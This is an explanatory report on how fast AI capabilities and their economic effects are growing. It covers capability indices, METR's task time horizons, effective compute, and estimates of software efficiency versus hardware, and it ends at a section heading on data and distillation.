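# The uncertain rate and effects of AI progress, and how AI hardware and software develop together

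## What is meant by the rate of AI progress and its effects?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what computer systems can do on tasks that once required human thought. People state its rate in different units, including dollars spent on data centres, test scores, numbers of users, and jobs lost or gained. These units measure four separate quantities. Inputs are the money, computer chips, data and researchers that go into building AI. Capabilities are what the finished systems can do. Use is who applies them, to which tasks and how often. Effects are the resulting changes in output, employment, safety and many other areas.

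People often confuse different measures of AI progress and its effects. In a briefing on AI and economic growth, the US think tank Brookings (2026) noted that discussions of productivity can conflate a model's ability, particular workers' gains on particular tasks, and economy-wide statistics. A model can improve quickly while economy-wide productivity barely changes.

### Inputs, capabilities, use and effects

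Most leading AI systems are built on a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means feeding the network examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit the work because they do many calculations at once. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and reward it for good answers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) FLOP by 2025.

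Researchers compare the capabilities of models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One well-known benchmark, GPQA Diamond, consists of PhD-level science questions. Some researchers combine many benchmarks into a single capability index, and others estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. All of these measure usefulness only indirectly. For example, *AI as Normal Technology* notes that models can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that good test results do not reliably predict results in real settings.

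The breadth of AI use is the share of people or firms that use AI at all, and its depth is how far AI changes the way they work. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

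Fast growth in one quantity therefore need not mean fast growth in the next. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with the help of language models of different sizes and ages. Training compute grew about sixfold a year across the models sampled. That growth alone cut the time people needed by 4.8% a year, or about three minutes from an hour's task. Better algorithms and users' learning accounted for somewhat less than half of the total time saved. These figures are for the tasks and models tested, and tasks that earlier models could not do at all might show a very different pattern.

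Recent technical advances in AI have coincided with little reported change in employment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists recent AI results that include translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of a US Census Bureau survey from roughly the same period. In the winter of 2023–24, when about 5% of firms used AI, 94.6% said that it had not changed their total employment. Two years later, use had roughly doubled, and 95.7% said the same.

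AI's effects can also change faster than its capabilities. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's impact on labour, argues that firms may redesign teams and roles around tools they already have. Demand for labour could then shift even while headline capabilities appear stable. The use and effects of a capability can keep growing for years after it first appears.

### Exponential growth, doubling times and logarithmic scales

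A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount each year, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor each year. Many inputs to AI have grown exponentially. The November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable at any given time) has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

Doubling time is another way to express the same growth. A quantity that multiplies by *g* each year doubles every log 2 ÷ log *g* years. If *g* is 5, it doubles every 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Differences in the annual factor compound. Over five years, a quantity that multiplies by 5 each year grows by a factor of 3,125, while one that multiplies by 1.49 grows by a factor of about 7.

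Such numbers soon grow too large for an ordinary chart, so researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. Each tenfold increase is an order of magnitude (OOM). Growth of 5 times a year is about 0.7 OOMs a year, and growth of 1.49 times a year is about 0.17.

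On a logarithmic chart, a point that looks only slightly off the line may be off by a factor of two or three. Capability also has no natural scale. Epoch AI's capability index has recently risen by a steady 14 points a year while training compute has multiplied. Whether that counts as steady or accelerating progress depends on how much capability each index point represents.

### Effective compute

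Developers can get a better model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. If a new method reaches the old result with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled. The developer can then use less compute for the same result, or use the original amount to get a more capable model.

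Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency relative to a chosen reference year. OpenAI compared the idea in 2020 to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. Training compute itself depends on how much a developer spends and on price-performance, the number of operations each dollar of hardware provides. Price-performance can improve even as chips become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but Epoch AI calculates that it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. Putting the pieces together gives an accounting identity:

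**effective compute = spending × price-performance × software efficiency**

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a developer trains one model this year and another next year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 million | $400 million | 4 | 2 |
| Price-performance (operations per dollar) | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 | 1 |
| Software efficiency (year 1 = 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
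| Effective compute (operations) | 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 16 | 4 |

Multiplying the three growth factors shows that effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 a year. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of each factor, and these add up to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Effective compute therefore doubles every three months, although spending, the fastest-growing factor, doubles every six. When analysts say that spending caused half of the growth, they mean half of its logarithm, or two of the four doublings.

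Real estimates follow the same arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying this by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in training compute, although the estimates cover different years. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, multiply 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year. Their 2.5 refers to total investment in computing hardware, while Epoch AI's 3.5 refers to the cost of individual training runs, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

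Errors multiply too. If each of three factors might be 1.5 times too high or too low, their product might be off by a factor of 3.4. The error also grows over time. Doubling every year gives a 32-fold increase after five years, while quadrupling every year gives a 1,024-fold increase. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn that the true overall rate could be much higher or lower than their estimate.

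The identity is sound as bookkeeping but weaker as a forecasting tool, because people usually treat its three factors as independent, as if a developer could halve spending without affecting software efficiency. That holds for some software improvements, but others are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit changes with the amount of training compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports tests of both kinds on small language models. Several techniques helped at every size tested, while techniques that earlier work had linked to large-scale training made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. The experiments stopped well short of frontier scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the same doubt about whether measured efficiency gains persist across scales. Where they do not, software efficiency has no single value,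 and cutting spending would reduce two factors in the identity at once.

The identity has no term for researchers' labour, which acts mainly through software efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth of about 140% a year in the headcount of AI laboratories since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and growth of 3.7 times a year in compute spending. Because both are rising so quickly, it is hard to tell which of them produced a given improvement in software.

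Hardware and software also affect each other, which is the main reason the factors move together. Cheaper computing lets researchers run more experiments and so find better methods sooner. OpenAI pointed out that more efficient algorithms have a similar effect, because they reduce the time and money each experiment needs. Successful software in turn influences what chip designers build, and better models lead investors to pay for more chips. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now also routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate training data.

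### Three kinds of uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty about AI exists because facts are measured badly. For example, the US Census Bureau has repeatedly changed the wording of its survey of businesses, as the software developer Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services", and afterwards whether it had used AI in "any of its business functions". The share answering yes jumped from about 10% to 17%, which St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes to the new question rather than a sudden surge in adoption. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence or SI", in response to an executive order. Inputs are also hard to measure, because developers often keep their training compute private and outsiders have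 to estimate it.

Even perfect records of the past would not remove uncertainty about the model, meaning the theory that links causes to outcomes. Scaling laws, for example, are observed regularities that relate training compute to an AI system's error rate. Bengio and colleagues caution that they may not hold beyond the range in which people have tested them, and that they predict technical scores rather than value to users. Genewein and colleagues show how much forecasts can depend on the choice of theory. Exponential growth in effective compute yields only steady progress if each new step in capability requires ten times as much of it, but exponential progress if capability grows in proportion to it.

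The same difficulty arises between capabilities and effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a dispute over how fast AI as able as people would transform the economy. Those who expect fast change point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Others reply that sign-ups are the wrong comparison, and that regulation, liability and the reorganisation of firms will slow deeper change whatever the models can do. The weak economic effects so far are equally consistent with slow integration and with the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first bear the cost of reorganising and see the gains later. It will be hard to tell which explanation is right from more data like this.

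A third source of uncertainty is human choices that have not yet been made and so cannot yet be measured. Bengio and colleagues judge that chip production is unlikely to halt the growth of training compute before 2030 if investment continues, but nobody knows whether it will. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that whether AI assists workers or replaces them depends on the organisations that employ them and those organisations' incentives, rather than on the technology itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and people can intervene at many points. Forecasts may also alter these choices. Investors who expect rapid progress may fund the chips that bring it about,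 and a government that expects a particular harm may pass a law that prevents it.

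## How fast are capabilities improving, and why do the measures disagree?

Most public debate about the speed of AI progress relies on two measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI. The other comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and for the best models that length has doubled about every four months. Both measures point to faster progress since 2024 than before, but researchers disagree about how much faster it is and whether the same holds outside mathematics and programming.

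### How a capability index is built

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of MMLU, a test of general knowledge published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Scores then levelled off at around 90%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get above 93% without cheating. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that the differences between them could be chance. Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test from early 2025, is also becoming saturated. The best score was 13.4% at its release and 44.7% by April 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

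Replacing a saturated test with a harder one breaks the record, because nobody knows how many points on the old test equal one point on the new. A capability index gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. Its basic formula is:

**probability of success = σ(a(θ − b))**

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, and *b* is the difficulty of the question or benchmark. The slope *a* determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, because σ(0) is 0.5.

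Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models take two benchmarks.

| | Easy benchmark (a = 1, b = 0) | Hard benchmark (a = 2, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X (θ = 1) | σ(1) = 73% | σ(−2) = 12% |
| Model Y (θ = 2.5) | σ(2.5) = 92% | σ(1) = 73% |

The models are 1.5 units apart, but the gap in their scores is 19 percentage points on one benchmark and 61 on the other. If X had taken only the easy benchmark and Y only the hard one, both would have scored 73%, and the formula would still put Y 1.5 units ahead, provided enough other models had taken both benchmarks to establish how much harder the second is. The formula also describes saturation. On the easy benchmark, a model with an ability of 5 scores 99.3% and a model with an ability of 6 scores 99.8%, so a full unit of ability changes the score by only half a percentage point.

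Researchers know only the scores and have to infer the abilities and difficulties from them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set every ability and difficulty to zero, then had a computer adjust the numbers until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The estimated ability of frontier models rose smoothly over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the calculation used neither release dates nor training compute. The ECI applies the same approach to newer data.

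A single number leaves out how a model's performance varies between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Rankings at the top therefore depend on which tests are included. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also led on a version limited to mathematics, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on a version limited to software engineering.

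### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

The scores do not determine the units of the index. In the example, the formula gives the same scores if every θ and *b* doubles and every *a* halves, or if 100 is added to every θ and *b*. Someone therefore has to pick two reference points, much as Celsius picked the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so growth of 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points a year.

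Such conversions do not affect comparisons of speed. If growth goes from 7 points a year to 14, it has doubled in any units of this kind. Stretching the scale unevenly can change these comparisons without changing the predicted scores. For example, let T = e^θ and B = e^b. The formula becomes Tᵃ ÷ (Tᵃ + Bᵃ), which gives the same predicted score for every model on every benchmark. Suppose θ starts at 0, rises by 1 in each of two years and rises by 2 in the third. Measured by θ, progress doubled in the third year. Over the same period T goes from 1 to 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, so its gain in the third year was about ten times its gain in the second. Benchmark scores cannot show which measure is right, because both fit them equally well. The choice depends on what the number is meant to represent, such as economic value or the difficulty of the research a model can do.

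Some measures do have natural units, among them perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and hours of human work. METR uses hours.

### How METR estimates time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where no reliable time is available, someone estimates it. AI models then attempt each task several times, and a program usually marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

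**probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))**

This is the item-response formula with the logarithm of human time *t* in place of difficulty. The slope β corresponds to *a*, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

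A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and models usually finish them much sooner. The even chance of success at that length is an average, so a model's chance on any one task may be higher or lower. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, for example, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who already knows the code might need much less time.

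METR first estimated in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend after enlarging the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at about 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, or 4.3 months. About half of the drop from 196 days to 131 therefore comes from looking only at recent models, and about half from changing the tasks. The new figure of 131 days is within the uncertainty range of the old estimate for recent models, which was 129 to 211 days.

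The test soon ran out of hard tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. If a model succeeds on nearly everything, METR can tell that its horizon is long but cannot set an upper limit. None of the tasks took people more than about 30 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had just tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is 6.5 times the bottom, which amounts to almost a year of progress if horizons double every four months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an even wider interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours to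 8 or 20.

Horizon estimates also depend on the curve fitted to the data. In a review of its own methods, METR (2026) changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks. METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The human times are also rough, with about 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length.

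Most of these errors affect the length of the horizon more than the speed at which it grows. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task is half as long as METR believes, every horizon halves but the doubling time stays the same. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the doubling time. METR may, for instance, have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

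Equal steps on METR's chart may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect tasks longer than 30 hours to follow the same pattern as shorter ones.

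METR has since added longer tasks. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and work relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Extending the test further will be expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR would also need to find someone with the right skills who could spare a month.

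### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs. In the formulas below, *y* is capability, *t* is time in years, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

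| Curve | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new rate with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet | A constant rate that may change once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
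| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Growth in proportion to the level reached |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Growth without limit by a fixed date |

Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and tested the predictions against later models. They then added the next data point, refitted the curves, and repeated this until they had used all the data. They mainly compared the curves by their average error over the six months after each fit's last data point. They also prepared the data in four ways, such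 as counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Reasoning models also arrived alongside heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, and the study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

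Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why the speed-up did not appear. Alternatively, the speed-up may be there but hard to detect, because the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

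Ho and colleagues had earlier found a similar acceleration in their index. They estimated that growth nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's later result is stronger because it is based on several measures and on predictions of later data. However, the three measures are not fully independent. All rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and the ECI and METR's horizons track each other closely.

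### Why curves that fit equally well diverge

Over a short period, many different curves look almost the same. Suppose an index starts at 0 and reaches 48 points after three years. A quadratic curve, 10t + 2t², fits both values. So do an exponential curve, 42.25(e^0.253t − 1), and a hyperbolic one, 988 ÷ (9.5 − t) − 104. During those three years the curves are never more than about 0.4 points apart, far too little to detect in real benchmark data.

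| Curve | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 48 | 132 | 252 |
| Exponential | 48 | 151 | 370 |
| Hyperbolic | 48 | 178 | 1,872 |

Half a year later the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite. The three formulas differ mainly in how fast the acceleration itself grows, which has little effect near the data but a very large effect far from it. Better measurement of the past three years would help only slightly, but two or three more years of results would rule out at least one curve.

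The same problem applies to a slowdown. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Even two exponential curves soon diverge. If the best horizon is now 40 hours, it will reach about two working years by late 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, but only about 11 working weeks if it doubles every seven months.

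People who extend these curves therefore need a reason to prefer one beyond how well it fits the data. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a common argument for growth faster than exponential, which is that a model that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks should need little more for a task of several months. One reader objected that people do not develop this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks is not necessarily ready to lead a project of a million lines of code. An argument for a slowdown is that developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but they cannot keep expanding it at that rate once it uses a large share.

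### What distorts the measures

Developers can raise a model's score by training for the test, even unintentionally. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original test took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems. METR checked for this by leaving out the tasks it had published. For most models the 50% horizon changed by no more than 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, to just over seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks. METR thinks the high scores were genuine, because most of the difference came from a handful of optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. With so few long tasks, a real strength in one narrow area can raise the estimate in the same way as training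 on the test.

The concentration on mathematics and programming is probably a larger distortion. Computers can check proofs and run programs, so these problems are easy to use both as tests and as training material for reinforcement learning. The best-measured skills are therefore also the ones developers can most easily improve. METR found that success rates dropped substantially when people judged all of a model's work instead of letting a program mark it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives two results from the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show the level models have reached, but it would take results from several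 years to tell whether judgement is improving more slowly than programming.

Results from real work support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so horizons on real work would be only a year and a half behind if they also doubled every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but they are a reason not to apply METR's doubling time to work in general. Other researchers test models directly on paid work, such as the freelance projects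 in the Remote Labor Index.

Published measurements also leave out many models. METR has limited staff and skips some releases, and in mid-2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Developers also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's version of the capability index, which includes these internal models. The data from public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9, close to the rough doubling in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

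The two versions of the index may measure slightly different things. In spring 2026 outside analysts put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's scale, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contained more programming and more multi-step tasks. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data, and that the analysts had only converted it to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier models had been behind the industry's best, so Mythos could be a large improvement on them and still be on trend for the industry.

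## Can software's share of progress be separated from hardware's?

Growth in effective compute combines growth in training compute and growth in software efficiency, so separating their shares requires an estimate of each. Outsiders can estimate training compute from the chips a developer used and how long they ran. Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they infer it from how well models of different dates perform for the compute they used. Their estimates of its growth range from about 2 times a year to 50 or more. Better records would narrow that range, but some software improvements help more at larger scales, and their benefit can't be credited to either factor alone. Software's share affects whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips, and how effective a legal cap on training compute would remain.

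### Two ways to estimate software efficiency

The simpler method is to pick a score and track how much compute developers need to reach it. In 2020, OpenAI researchers did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, which means training efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The newer model used about the same training compute but does much better on MMLU. Estimates of how much compute an older GPT model would have needed for the same score imply that training efficiency grew 2 to 5 times a year.

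MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the same method to many models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The author, Aaron Scher, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a best-fit line through them. From these lines, Scher estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, which may be faster than the leading developer can create new ones.

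The second method fits a formula that relates capability to compute, and treats whatever compute does not explain as software. Ho and colleagues used the scores from their capability index:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

If capability equals *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*, then *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* represents the quality of the software. *k* can be estimated from families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so that only compute differed. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. With that value, *b* can be calculated for every other model from its capability and compute. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln(training compute) by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77. This is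 equivalent to multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6, so software efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of this method to produce the most frequently quoted estimate, that software efficiency roughly tripled each year. It studied hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and assumed that software efficiency grew exponentially and was the same for every developer at any given date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead uses time horizons to measure capability. Within both the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope. From this, the paper estimates that software efficiency improves by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

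### How far the estimates differ

| Estimate | Method | Growth a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Formula with a time trend | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Formula, using time horizons | 3× to 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, main result | Formula, using model families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, second result | Direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
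| MIRI | Fixed score | 20× | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |
| Anson Ho's best guess (2026) | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

The estimate in the last row comes from Ho's February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Unlike most of the others, it is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. Ho is confident only that software efficiency improves severalfold each year, and says the exact guess might change from day to day.

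The range of estimates for software progress is too wide to show whether hardware or software has contributed more. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year. If software efficiency doubles each year, software accounts for 30% of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, software's share is 59%, and if it grows fiftyfold, 71%.

Agreement between estimates is sometimes weak evidence, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three similar figures, with compute or cost halving every 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Two concern training, and the 6-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about a fourfold gain each year. The third concerns the cost of running a finished model, and the post attributes that fall in cost mostly to developers training small models on the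 output of large ones.

### Why the ranges are so wide

These studies require a release date, a capability score and a training compute figure for each model, and many models lack at least one of these, so a trend may rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that monthly rate, compute requirements would fall by a factor of about 244 million (5¹²) in a year. The comparison mostly reflects the difference between two companies, but in a small dataset a pair like this can change the whole trend.

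The formula method also relies on few models. Ho and colleagues had three families of four models each. Llama 2 gave a *k* of 0.20 and software growth of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gave a *k* of 0.12 and growth of 20 times a year. A low *k* means extra compute helps less, so the formula attributes more of the recent gains to software. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

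They compared models within families because newer models usually have both more compute and better software than older ones. A single line drawn through all models would count some of the gains from software as gains from compute, and *k* would be too high.

The 2024 study also did not account for differences between developers. If developers with a lot of compute have better or worse methods than those with little, the calculation attributes too much or too little progress to compute and the rest to software. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true software progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study found. Ho, who led the study, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

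The largest gap in the data is on post-training. Developers publish very little about how much compute they spend on it, so nobody can calculate a reliable trend. According to Ho's newsletter, early reasoning models improved results on certain science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have, and other single post-training techniques were usually equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase. These partial figures are for one-off gains, not yearly rates. Anthropic has given an informal figure of a threefold gain per year without explaining it.

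Training models to do well on benchmarks may also inflate the estimates. Ho lowers them only slightly to account for this, because some of what models learn this way carries over to other tasks.

### Better data and distillation

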